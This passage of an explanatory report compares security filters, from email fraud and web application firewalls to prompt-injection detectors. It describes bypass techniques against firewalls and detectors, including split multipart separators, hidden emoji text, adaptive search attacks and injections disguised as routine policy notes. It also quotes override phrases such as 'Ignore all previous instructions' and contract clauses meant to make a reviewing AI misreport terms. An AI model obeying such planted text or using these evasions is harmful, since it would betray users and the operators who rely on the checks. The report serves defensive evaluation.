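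Authentication often does not help either. Criminals can register a domain that differs from a supplier's by one letter, and mail from it will pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They also break into real mailboxes and reply within existing conversations. The message then comes from the right address, with a good reputation, and refers to an invoice the recipient is expecting.

The economics also favour the attacker. In 2024 the FBI received about 21,000 complaints of business email compromise, with losses of about $2.8 billion. The average loss was around $130,000, nearly fifty times what Storm's 348 million altered advertisements would have earned. Criminals who hope for that much can profitably spend days studying one company, so a filter that makes each attempt somewhat more expensive will not deter many of them. Language models have reduced the work of research and writing, and they remove the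 spelling mistakes that used to give some fraudsters away.

Filters can look for other signs, such as a first message from a domain that resembles a known supplier's, or a familiar contact writing from another country. Both also happen for innocent reasons, and fraud is so rare among ordinary business messages that most alarms may be false. A more dependable defence is an accounts department rule that nobody changes a supplier's bank details without telephoning a number already on file. If employees follow the rule, it works even when every filter has failed. A prompt injection written for one company's agent has many of the same advantages as a fraudulent invoice.

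### Who bought the filter companies

In the early 2000s many organisations bought spam filtering from specialists. Within about four years, larger companies had bought most of the leading ones.

| Year | Buyer | Company bought | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Symantec | Brightmail | $370 million |
| 2005 | Microsoft | FrontBridge | Not disclosed |
| 2007 | Cisco | IronPort | $830 million |
| 2007 | Google | Postini | $625 million |
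| 2008 | Symantec | MessageLabs | $695 million |

Symantec and Cisco wanted email filters to sell alongside their other security products. Brightmail ran a large network of decoy mailboxes, and IronPort had one of the best-known databases of sender reputation, so the buyers also acquired data that a new competitor would have needed years to collect. Broadcom acquired Brightmail and MessageLabs in 2019, when it bought Symantec's enterprise business.

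Google and Microsoft bought spam filters for their own mail services. Google moved Postini's customers to its business email package and retired the separate product. Microsoft developed FrontBridge's service into the filter that now comes with its hosted business mailboxes. Organisations that moved their mail from their own servers to these two companies got spam filtering as part of the price. Microsoft had done something similar with antivirus, but mail providers had a stronger technical reason to include the filter, because they already held the complaints and sending records it needed.

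Independent vendors survived by selling protection against the attacks that the included filters missed. Proofpoint, whose spam scores Pearce and Landers had copied in 2019, was sold to the investment firm Thoma Bravo for $12.3 billion in 2021, far more than any of the earlier deals. Another investment firm bought its competitor Mimecast for $5.8 billion the following year. Newer companies such as Abnormal connect directly to a customer's Microsoft or Google mailboxes and learn who normally writes to whom, to flag unusual requests for payment. They depend on access controlled by Microsoft and Google, both of which also sell phishing protection.

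## Web application firewalls and the card-payment rule that required them

A mail provider can judge a message partly by the sender's record, but a website has to answer first-time visitors, who may be customers or attackers. A web application firewall (WAF) therefore relies mainly on the content of each request. Many buyers adopted WAFs because of a payment card industry rule. In 2008 the rule began to require merchants either to review their web applications for flaws or to put a WAF in front of them. Since March 2025, a review alone no longer satisfies the rule.

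### How a WAF scores a request

A browser sends a request whenever someone opens a page or submits a form. The request contains an address, technical headers and often a body with whatever the visitor typed. A WAF splits the request into these fields and compares them with its rules. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks a request if a certain field contains "DROP TABLE", a command that deletes part of a database. If the rule treats capital and lowercase letters alike, it will also block a furniture shop customer whose delivery note says "drop table and chairs at the back door".

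Many commercial firewalls use or build on the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of rules from the security non-profit OWASP. It adds up evidence instead of blocking at the first match. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes the procedure:

1. The firewall runs its rules on the request. Each rule that matches adds points according to its severity: 5 for "critical", 4 for "error", 3 for "warning" and 2 for "notice".
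2. The firewall compares the total with a threshold, normally 5, and rejects the request if the total is at least that high.
3. If the request gets through, the firewall scores the application's reply in the same way, with a threshold of 4, and can withhold it. This may catch a reply that leaks data.

The administrator also chooses a "paranoia level" from 1 to 4. Each higher level adds stricter rules to those of the levels below it. Suppose our customer writes "Please drop table & chairs at O'Brien's back door". The rules in the table below are invented, but the point values are the real defaults.

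| Paranoia level | What the added rule looks for | Points added | Total | Result at a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A complete database command | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| 2 | "Drop" followed by "table" | 3 | 3 | Passes |
| 3 | An apostrophe in the same field as a command word | 5 | 8 | Blocked |
| 4 | Any character except letters, digits and basic punctuation | 5 | 13 | Blocked |

The shop could let the message through at level 3 by raising the threshold to 10, but the firewall would then also let through any attack that matched only one critical rule. More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20, but a rarer attack may match a single rule and score 5. OWASP CRS therefore recommends a threshold of 5.

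Rules in this system only add points, so padding a request with innocent words does not lower its score, although padding worked against Cylance's model and against spam filters that weighed words. But a long, complicated, legitimate request can collect enough points to reach the threshold. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites for other companies, warns that ordinary file uploads may trigger the strictest of its three thresholds.

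Cloudflare offers OWASP thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default, all much higher than the 5 that OWASP CRS recommends. In Cloudflare's *OWASP evaluation example*, a request matches six rules and scores 26. The firewall challenges the request at a threshold of 25 but takes no action at the default. At a threshold of 5, the first match would have been enough to trigger a challenge. Cloudflare also runs its own rules, so its customers do not depend on the OWASP score alone, but a buyer learns little from hearing that a product "includes the OWASP rules".

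The strictest rules can stop previously unseen attacks. Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library, came to light in December 2021. According to OWASP CRS's *How CRS contributes to PCI DSS compliance*, level 4, the strictest, blocked attacks on it before the team had written a rule for them, because that level allows so few characters. The same rules often block legitimate traffic. Acquia, a web hosting company, reports that most customers are comfortable at level 1 or 2, because higher levels require more exceptions for their own applications. OWASP CRS recommends level 3 for online banking and describes tuning as essential at that level.

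### Alert-only mode, learning mode and virtual patching

False alarms depend on what a site's visitors normally send, so an administrator usually starts a new firewall in alert-only mode. The firewall logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through, and the administrator corrects the rules that caused false alarms. *Migrating CRS 3 to 4 part 4 scoring* (2026) advises at least a week in this mode after an upgrade. A week may be too short for a site with a monthly billing run, and the new rules don't protect the site during that time. Christian Folini, one of the developers of the paranoia levels, recommends blocking from the first day with a very high threshold, even 10,000, and lowering it in stages as the false alarms disappear.

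In learning mode, the firewall monitors ordinary traffic and builds a description of the input each page should receive. It might learn that the "quantity" field on an order form always contains a number of up to three digits, and later reject anything else. The card industry's guidance calls this a positive model because it lists what is allowed, while a negative model lists known attacks. A positive model can stop an unfamiliar attack, but it also blocks customers when the site changes, and it may accept an attack that was already under way during learning. It also needs fields with narrow limits, which a chatbot's text box doesn't have, although the calls an AI agent makes to its tools may.

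Virtual patching means writing a firewall rule for a particular flaw. Suppose a researcher finds that an online shop's software runs any command placed in its "coupon" field. The shop may need weeks to test and install the repaired version. In the meantime, its firewall can reject coupons that contain anything except letters and digits. SecurityMetrics' *PCI 6.6* says a WAF can also protect third-party software whose source code the operator cannot get.

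The shop's software remains vulnerable to any request that gets past the firewall rule. Removing the flaw requires changing the application itself. For SQL injection, that means using parameterised queries, which keep typed text separate from database commands.

### From AppShield to Requirement 6.6

Perfecto Technologies, later called Sanctum, launched AppShield, an early WAF, in 1999. It derived its rules from the pages a site sent to visitors. If a page offered three shirt sizes, for instance, AppShield could reject an order for a fourth. By 2002, before any card-industry rule required WAFs, 60 of the 100 largest American companies had reportedly used it. In November of that year, the programmer Ivan Ristić released ModSecurity, a free WAF that ran inside the Apache web server.

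The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa, maintains the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). The standard covers organisations that store, process or transmit card data, and companies follow it because their contracts for accepting cards require it. In April 2008 the council explained Requirement 6.6, which would take effect on 30 June (PCI Security Standards Council, 2008). A merchant could comply by installing a web application firewall or by reviewing its web applications. The review could be manual or automated, and could examine the source code or test the running application.

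The PCI Security Standards Council would have preferred merchants to both review their applications and use a WAF. Its *Application Reviews and Web Application Firewalls Clarified* (2008) accepts either one because doing both might cost too much and be too complex to run. According to the guidance, a proper review can protect a site at least as well as a WAF, provided the company fixes the flaws before the application goes online. It also warns that merely installing a product does not ensure compliance, and that companies still need to develop their software securely.

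For a manager with a deadline, however, a WAF was more convenient than a review. A review produces a list of flaws that programmers have to fix, and the company has to repeat the review as the application changes. A company could put a WAF in front of the application without changing its code. According to SC Media's *Good web application security requires multiple approaches*, some in the security industry boasted that a WAF was the best way to comply. Out-Law, a legal news service, observed that the either/or choice led many companies to rely too much on a single approach.

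PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v3.2.1 to v.4.0 Summary of Changes* (2022) explains that version 4.0 of the standard added Requirement 6.4.2, which removes the option of reviewing web applications instead of using a firewall. The requirement was a recommendation until 31 March 2025 and is now mandatory. The council revised the standard in June 2024 without adding or removing any requirements. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the council invited comments on the current text in June and July 2026.

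### What Requirement 6.4.2 demands

The requirement calls for an "automated technical solution" that "continually detects and prevents web-based attacks". WithPCI's *Requirement 6.4.2* reproduces the four minimum conditions:

- The solution sits in front of the public web application, with settings that detect and prevent attacks.
- It is running, and up to date "as applicable".
- It produces audit logs.
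- Its settings "either block web-based attacks or generate an alert that is immediately investigated".

The last condition is weaker than the opening words suggest, because a company can comply without blocking anything. An attack may need only a few requests to copy a customer database, so an analyst who opens the alert five minutes later may be too late to prevent it. Still, the council had reasons to allow alerts. A shop loses a sale whenever its firewall wrongly blocks an order, and the 2008 guidance warned that a WAF might block large uploads or text in foreign character sets until someone adjusted it. Investigating every alert immediately is also demanding, because the company needs someone on duty day and night and most alerts may be false.

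Vendors describe this condition differently. Fastly says its WAF can satisfy it in either logging or blocking mode. Fortra tells customers that the standard leaves "no room for ambiguity" and requires a product that actively prevents attacks.

The four conditions set no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. They do not require anyone to test the firewall with attacks, and they do not specify which rules it must use or how strict it must be. They do not require a WAF by name, although SecurityMetrics' *What’s Changed with 4.0.1?* tells merchants that they must have one "of some kind". AWS, Amazon's cloud business, publishes a guide to the standard in which the assessor checks this requirement by examining settings and logs and interviewing staff. A firewall at the lowest paranoia level with a lenient threshold could pass that check.

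Other parts of the standard make up for some of this. Merchants must develop software securely, install patches for critical flaws within a month and hire or train people to run penetration tests, which are staged attacks on their systems. Requiring a fixed detection rate would also have been hard. The council would have needed an official collection of attacks for testing, and WAF vendors would probably have tuned their products to it, as antivirus vendors did with the WildList.

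### Whether the rule sold firewalls

The clearest statement that the rule drove WAF purchases comes from the industry. F5's *How to Address PCI DSS Requirement 6.6* calls the requirement "a boon to WAF vendors", whose product suddenly became a "check-box" purchase. F5 has a reason to make WAF buyers sound unthinking, because although it sells WAFs, the article promotes another of its products for the parts of the requirement that a WAF does not cover.

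In *A WAF does not make you PCI compliant* (2009), published about eight months after Requirement 6.6 took effect, Palo Alto Networks said that one of the most common questions it heard about the card standard was whether its network firewall counted as a WAF and would satisfy 6.6. The answer was no. Customers who asked this were evidently starting from the requirement and looking for something that met it.

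Two accounts of individual purchases come from vendor marketing. In Fastly's *Maritz achieves easy-to-manage enterprise web security and PCI compliance*, a company that runs loyalty programmes bought a WAF to meet requirement 6.6 without slowing its websites. It tried the product on 5% of its systems and eventually used it on up to 90% of its applications. Fastly says the ticketing company Eventbrite bought one both to comply and because it had lost confidence in its vulnerability scanners, which had missed serious weaknesses.

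The rule brought in buyers, but this evidence does not show how many or what share of the market they made up. A rise in sales after 2008 would not show this either, because attacks on websites were also growing and companies were moving more of their business online. A better test would compare purchases by companies that handle card data with purchases by similar companies that do not. Companies can also use a firewall bought for compliance in ways the rule does not require, as Maritz did with automatic blocking and virtual patching.

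### Requests that the firewall and the application read differently

Attackers have long disguised the hostile part of a request, for example by encoding some of its characters, and vendors have long added rules to undo such disguises. Akhavani and colleagues instead left the hostile part unchanged and altered the structure around it, looking for requests that the firewall and the application behind it would interpret differently.

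One of their examples uses a form submission in several parts, with a header that gives the line of text separating them. The researchers' request gave a false separator first, then the real one split into two pieces, in an unusual but valid notation. The firewall used the first separator listed, so it read one harmless field and ignored everything after it. The application joined the two pieces, divided the request at the real separator and read the attack.

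The researchers tested Cloudflare, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, AWS WAF and ModSecurity at their default settings, with popular web frameworks behind them. They chose simple attacks that every firewall blocked, then used an automated tool to send 373,670 altered versions. They counted a version as successful only if it got past the firewall and the application read the attack correctly, since firewalls let through many garbled requests that no application can use.

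After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,207 bypasses, which they sorted into 24 classes. They counted each combination of firewall and framework separately, so the same idea can be counted more than once. The tool was searching for weaknesses rather than imitating real traffic, so the total can't be read as a failure rate. Every framework they tried was vulnerable to at least one bypass. It is unclear whether they bypassed the AWS firewall, because the paper's summary includes it among the five with confirmed bypasses but a table marks it as not bypassed.

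How much the method matters depends on how many sites accept multi-part forms. The researchers took the password-reset pages of 100 popular websites, excluded about half for reasons such as language, and resubmitted the remaining forms in the multi-part format. More than 90% of those sites accepted it, even though their own pages used a simpler format. An attacker can therefore often choose the format that the firewall parses worst.

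Adding more attack patterns would not solve this problem, because the firewall looks for them in the wrong place. The researchers built a tool called HTTP-Normalizer, which checks each request strictly against the official standards and corrects or rejects any that are irregular. The tool stopped all of the bypasses they had found. However, some legitimate software also sends irregular requests, so a site that rejects them all may lose visitors.

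### React2Shell

React is a very popular library for building web pages, and Next.js, made by the hosting company Vercel, is a framework based on it. Late in 2025 the researcher Lachlan Davidson found that certain versions let a visitor run any code on the server with a single request, without logging in. According to *React2Shell* (Davidson, 2025), he reported the flaw to Meta, which created React, on 29 November. The developers announced it and released fixed versions on 3 December, and a working public exploit was circulating about 30 hours later.

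The large hosting and security companies had firewall rules in place before the announcement. *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* describes how Vercel had privately warned Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and others. Cloudflare also gave its rules to customers on its free plan, and set them to block by default. This virtual patching protected many sites whose operators had not yet heard of the flaw.

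Cloudflare's two main rules matched 582 million requests between 3 and 11 December, according to the company's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. Several of the busiest sources identified themselves as security companies' scanners, which look for vulnerable sites to warn their owners, so the figure is not a count of attacks. Cloudflare added one of the two rules later to catch requests designed to get round the other.

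Vercel offered $50,000 for each new technique for such bypasses, hoping to find them before criminals did. 116 researchers sent 156 reports, and Vercel paid $1 million for 20 techniques. One technique encoded the attack several times over, so a firewall that decoded it only once or twice missed it. Vercel's firewall now keeps decoding until there is nothing left to decode. Another technique avoided a colon that the rules checked for before a particular word.

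Vercel updated its firewall 20 times in the first 48 hours of the programme, and its average response time to reports fell from two hours to thirty minutes. It also turned every confirmed bypass into an automatic test, so that later changes could not accidentally reopen the gap. Most reports came on the first day, and the later ones were fewer and more sophisticated. This suggests the easy bypasses were running out, although Vercel would have seen the same pattern if some had never been submitted. Hacktron took part, and its *$170k in Bypasses* explains the gaps much as Akhavani and colleagues do. A general-purpose firewall does not interpret every request exactly as each application will, and a persistent attacker can exploit the difference.

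Vercel also added a second defence inside the application, which removed the ability to run code that the exploit relied on. No legitimate application used this ability in a trial, so removing it did no harm. The defence works without having to detect the attack, and it covers 96% of Vercel's traffic. It records every attempt it stops, and because those attempts have already got past the firewall, Vercel can count the firewall's misses, which few operators can do. Vercel called the firewall "extraordinarily effective" on this evidence, but it did not publish the count, and the record covers only sites it hosts.

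The fast response led to an outage. Cloudflare had been inspecting only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body, so an attacker might have hidden the exploit behind filler. On 5 December it began raising the limit to one megabyte. Cloudflare (2025) explains that an internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so engineers switched the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered an old programming error, and for about 25 minutes, customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned error messages to their visitors. As in the CrowdStrike outage, a gradual release would have limited the damage. The security vendor Miggo reports that Cloudflare later went back to its old limits because of false positives.

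### The case for buying time

The companies that ran these firewalls presented them as a stopgap. Vercel wrote that its protections "only buy time", and Cloudflare urged customers to install the repaired versions immediately. That time can be valuable, because PCI DSS gives merchants a month to install a critical patch, while the React2Shell exploit was public in little more than a day. A firewall rule that stops the public exploit and its simpler variants protects a site from most automated scanners during those weeks, since many of the people running them will move on to an easier target rather than develop a bypass.

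A firewall only delays a skilled attacker who wants one particular company's data, perhaps by days. The bounty produced 20 techniques, and someone outside the programme could have kept another for private use. The delay doesn't help unless the company installs the patch in that time, and some companies may feel less urgency to do so once they hear that their provider has blocked the attack.

Postponing repairs also becomes riskier as more flaws appear. Researchers found two more in the same part of React within days, and a larger group followed in May 2026. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that rules written for earlier flaws covered some of the new ones, and again tells customers to update at once.

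### How cloud and content delivery companies took over the WAF

The early WAF companies changed hands repeatedly. Watchfire bought Sanctum in 2004 and sold F5 the rights to AppShield, which F5 dropped in favour of its own product. Breach Security bought Ristić's company in 2006, and Trustwave bought Breach in 2010. Trustwave then released ModSecurity under a licence that made it easier for other companies to include in their products, and many did. Trustwave stopped supporting ModSecurity in 2024, and OWASP now maintains it.

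Meanwhile, the WAF moved from a box in the customer's building to a service on someone else's network. Content delivery companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly keep copies of their customers' pages on servers around the world, so that visitors can load them from nearby. These companies already receive and decrypt every request, so they can inspect it on the way. Amazon began offering a WAF to its cloud customers in 2015, and Microsoft and Google also built their own. Customers of these companies could now install a WAF by changing some settings. Fastly bought the WAF company Signal Sciences for $775 million in 2020. Imperva, one of the best-known specialists, remained independent of the cloud companies, and the French defence group Thales bought it for $3.6 billion in 2023. Several of these companies now also sell filters for AI applications.

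A provider that inspects traffic for millions of sites can learn from an attack on one and protect the rest within minutes. In December 2025 a handful of companies could shield much of the web before most site operators had acted. The outage two days later affected so many sites for the same reason.

### The firewall in the Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied the personal data of about 106 million people in the United States and Canada from the American bank Capital One. Most of them had applied for its credit cards. The bank kept the data in Amazon's cloud, and Thompson reached it through the bank's WAF. Brian Krebs, citing someone close to the investigation, reported that the WAF was a copy of ModSecurity that the bank had misconfigured.

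Thompson got the firewall to pass a request to an internal Amazon service that outsiders cannot reach directly. This service gives temporary passwords to programs running on a customer's machines. Because the request came through the firewall, the service returned a password for the firewall's account. That account had permission to list and read the bank's stored files, which the firewall did not need for inspecting web traffic. Thompson could then use the password to download the files from outside.

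Capital One learned of the theft in July, when a stranger emailed the bank about files posted online. An American banking regulator fined it $80 million the following year. The card industry had advised in its 2008 guidance that a good WAF should protect against attacks on itself. But even without detecting the attack, the bank could have limited the damage by giving the firewall an account that could not read customer files. Amazon later introduced a version of its password service that requires an extra step. A firewall tricked into forwarding a simple request usually cannot complete that step.

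## Prompt-injection detectors under test, 2022 to 2026

A web application firewall looks for attacks written in formal languages, such as database commands. A prompt injection can be any sentence that an AI model will act on, and many harmless sentences also give instructions. Developers have built detectors for these attacks since 2022, when prompt injection got its name. Published results vary widely, and one detector catches 95% of injections on one test and 2% on another. Most of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tries, what the developers trained the detector on, and how many false alarms the tester allows.

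### Four generations of detector

The simplest detectors are lists of phrases and pattern rules. A rule might match "ignore" or "forget" followed within a few words by "instructions". Munirathinam, who maintains the open-source detector prompt-shield, tested its rules on 8,276 attacks that had not been used to write them (*Beyond Pattern Matching*, 2026). The rules caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to disregard its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler injections, which contain no such wording.

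Rules can also add points to a score, as in a web application firewall. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) gave 3.6 points to an attempt to override earlier instructions and 2.8 to signs of evasion, such as encoded text. Their system also subtracts points when a text seems to discuss attacks for research or teaching, but only if none of the stronger signs is present. Otherwise, an attacker could lower the score by mentioning homework.

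From 2023, developers instead trained small classifiers on labelled attacks and harmless prompts, starting from a compact language model such as DeBERTa, which reads text but does not write it. The classifier estimates the probability that a new text is an attack, and normally flags the text if that probability is above 0.5. It can recognise a rephrased attack that no rule matches. It can also learn to associate single words with attacks, and flag a harmless question because it contains "ignore" or "system".

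A small classifier may not receive the same text as the model it protects. Peter Garraghan, head of the AI security testing company Mindgard, gives an example in Help Net Security's *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*. An attacker can hide text in the invisible data attached to an emoji. The classifier's software may discard that data before the classifier sees it, while the larger model reads the hidden text and follows it. Web application firewalls had the same weakness when they divided a request differently from the application.

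In 2026 several developers released classifiers built for agents. These mostly screen tool outputs, which are records, lists and confirmations in formats meant for programs. The Horizon-Labs detector was therefore trained on documents and tool outputs with instructions planted in them. Another detector, Sheltron, also takes a label for the source of each text. Labelling a text as a tool result instead of "other" cut Sheltron's false alarms on one set of harmless outputs from 28.6% to 10.6%.

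The fourth kind of detector is a large general-purpose model that acts as a judge. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that checks whether each tool call the agent proposes, and each result that comes back, fits what the user wanted. A judge can use this context, but it is slow. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, measured an average of 3.9 seconds per item for a judge based on GPT-5.5, compared with 44 milliseconds for a small classifier. Reading twenty tool results one after another would add about 78 seconds to a task. A judge also follows instructions, so an attacker can write instructions aimed at it.

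Newer kinds of detector have not made the older ones obsolete. Akinrele and Gowda found that a model using only the frequencies of words and word pairs was competitive with fine-tuned language models on a test whose harmless texts contained many suspicious words.

### Attacks revised against each defence

Until late 2025, developers mostly tested their defences on fixed collections of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four of the defences were detectors. The others added instructions to the model's prompt, trained the model further, or ran a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

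The team used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to work out which words to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- Search keeps the most promising attempts and asks a language model to improve them.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The team attacked the detectors using both search and people. The search started from an injection planted in something the agent would read, such as a calendar entry. After each attempt, it received a record of what the agent had done, whether the detector had flagged the text, and the detector's confidence. A second model rated the attempt from 1 to 10, and the search then generated new versions of the best ones, up to 800 attempts.

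The table shows results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, calendar and travel bookings. The "stock attack" is a well-known template that comes with AgentDojo. The search column gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, and the last column gives the median number of attempts in those scenarios.

| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Stock attack succeeded | Search succeeded | Attempts needed |
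|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard (Meta) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

These figures mean that a persistent attacker eventually got through in 90% of scenarios, usually after a few dozen attempts. People often misquote them as the share of attacks that the detectors missed. PIGuard, a research model, resisted attacks best, but it and Protect AI's detector roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks that the agent completed. Part of their resistance may come from blocking everything more often, since an agent that does less also gives an attacker fewer actions to hijack.

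The search's success rate also depended on the underlying model. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. The rate fell to 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor, but stayed at 75% with PromptGuard. The team expected a larger budget to raise these figures.

Better training may not help detectors much, because many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, such as a remark that company policy requires an extra step before the assistant can finish. Such a note is harmful only because the step serves the attacker. A detector without access to the user's request or the company's real policy could catch it only by flagging many genuine notes too.

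Blue41 describes a similar case involving an email assistant that forwarded messages by rules such as "send invoices to Finance". An attacker could add a line labelling the message, and the assistant would forward it according to those labels. The line contained no command that a text filter would flag as hostile.

Human attackers in the competition did even better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, only a little more than the search, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try. The attackers did not know which defence they were facing, or whether there was one, so hiding a detector's scores would not have stopped them.

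Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how many real attackers would bother. The team concluded that detectors are useful because they are easy to install and can stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. It also considered them limited, having got past every detector it tried, even when it combined several.

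### Benchmark scores and what the detector had already seen

A detector may also score much lower than advertised even when nobody adapts the attack to it. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, from October 2026, compares fifteen detectors on three tests. Two of them, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate agents, and τ-bench imitates customer service for a shop and an airline. The third, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

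Agents usually act differently from run to run, which makes it hard to say which tool outputs are harmless. The study avoided this problem by leaving out the AI model. Both simulations come with a list of the tool calls that solve each task. A program made those calls in a clean copy of the simulation and recorded the results, all of which were harmless. It then planted an attack in a second copy and made the same calls. Any result that differed from the clean one contained the injection.

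The second column below shows how many harmless AgentDojo tasks each detector would have stopped at its normal setting by flagging at least one tool output. For the other columns, the study reset each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless items in that test.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
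| Protect AI, version 2 (2024) | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PromptGuard 1 (2024) | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| PromptGuard 2, larger version (2025) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

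A company that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which catches almost no AgentDojo attacks at this false-positive rate. The study compared the tests' rankings of detectors using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Even between the two agent tests it was only 0.28, which could easily be chance.

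PIGuard's published training data helps explain the result. It included 1,116 complete BIPIA items, which contained 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half. The study therefore tested PIGuard only on attacks from the other half, and its score fell slightly, from 97.9% to 95.1%. PIGuard had not memorised those attacks, but the same generator had produced both halves and planted the attacks in the same kinds of email and table, so the test was much easier than one on a new kind of input would have been.

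The τ-bench attacks came from another public collection. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the collection's 62 attacks as short prompts, but the test placed the attacks inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the items containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. Training on an attack's wording did not help once the surrounding text changed, whereas a signature scanner would have caught every exact copy.

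Training and test data overlap often enough that some developers now report it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a compact guardrail, reports that at least 27.1% of one prompt-injection test overlapped with the guardrail's training data. The guardrail caught 99.9% of the attacks in that test. Antivirus laboratories had the same problem when vendors already held their test samples.

The false alarms are easier to predict, because a detector that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too. At its normal setting, PIGuard classified a message confirming a changed password as an attack with full confidence. Formatting seems to cause some of these errors. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records and leaving only their contents lowered PIGuard's false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught about as many attacks as before.

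These figures also explain how PIGuard could do best against Nasr and colleagues' search and almost worst here. At its normal setting, it catches about 73% of AgentDojo's stock attacks but also flags a fifth of the harmless outputs. When its threshold is set to limit false alarms to 1%, it misses nearly all of the attacks.

Still, the table shows progress. Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both agent tests while stopping no harmless tasks in AgentDojo and 1.6% of those in τ-bench. A search of five of its training datasets found no attacks from any of the three tests, so having seen the test attacks in training does not explain its lead. It had learned from inputs of the same form, which is what a buyer with an agent would want. The second version of Meta's PromptGuard caught 69.4% of AgentDojo attacks, up from 9.5% for the first, and stopped far fewer harmless tasks, but it did worse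 on BIPIA. The comparison holds the false-positive rate at 1%, so the newer detectors cannot have improved simply by flagging more.

Almost all the detectors struggled with the BIPIA injections that ask the model to do an unrelated but harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, the next best detector caught 39%, and the rest caught at most 20%. Two judges, based on models with seven and eight billion parameters, caught between 54% and 78% of attacks in the agent tests but no more than 15% on BIPIA.

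Every catch rate in the table is an upper bound on the detector's catch rate against an attacker who adapts, because the attacker can always send the stock attack and will change it only if the change works better. The researchers also chose each threshold after seeing the harmless test items, whereas a company has to choose in advance. Nobody has yet run Nasr and colleagues' search against Horizon-Labs, so it is unknown how far its 82.2% catch rate would fall.

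### Eleven guards and a pile of contracts

Legal contracts are a severe test of a detector's false-alarm rate because they consist largely of instructions. If a company uses AI to check contracts, the other party also has a motive to cheat, and could add a clause telling the AI to report that a missing guarantee is present or that an awkward one is absent.

In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), Heimann, Taylor and Jacob of Ivo AI, a contract-review company, ran eleven detectors on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. They split each contract into passages, usually of a few hundred words, and counted the contract as flagged if the detector flagged any passage. A typical contract had 13 passages, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of passages would wrongly flag about 12% of contracts if the errors were independent.

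Five pattern rules based on well-known attack phrases served as a comparison. They flagged two of the 683 clean commercial contracts and none of the public ones, and caught two of the nine attacks. No detector clearly beat the rules by catching more attacks without raising more false alarms. Some detectors flagged nearly every contract. The smaller version of PromptGuard 2 flagged no clean contracts but caught almost none of the attacks.

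The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged 60.6% of the clean commercial contracts, while the first version flagged only 0.6%. But the first version also barely reacted to the attacks, and neither version could reliably tell a contract with an injection from the same contract without one. Version 2 seems to have learned to treat legal language itself as a sign of injection. Adding "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" to a sentence raised its score as much as adding "Ignore all previous instructions".

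Horizon-Labs again ranked first at telling altered contracts from clean ones, but it flagged 12% to 15% of the clean ones at its normal setting. With the threshold reset to allow 1% false positives, it caught 32% of attacks on the public contracts and 38% on the commercial ones. It also reacted to a harmless clause that Heimann and colleagues inserted, so part of its score came from detecting changes to the text, whether or not they were attacks. The same detector had raised almost no false alarms on agent outputs, and its developers had trained it on documents as well as tool results.

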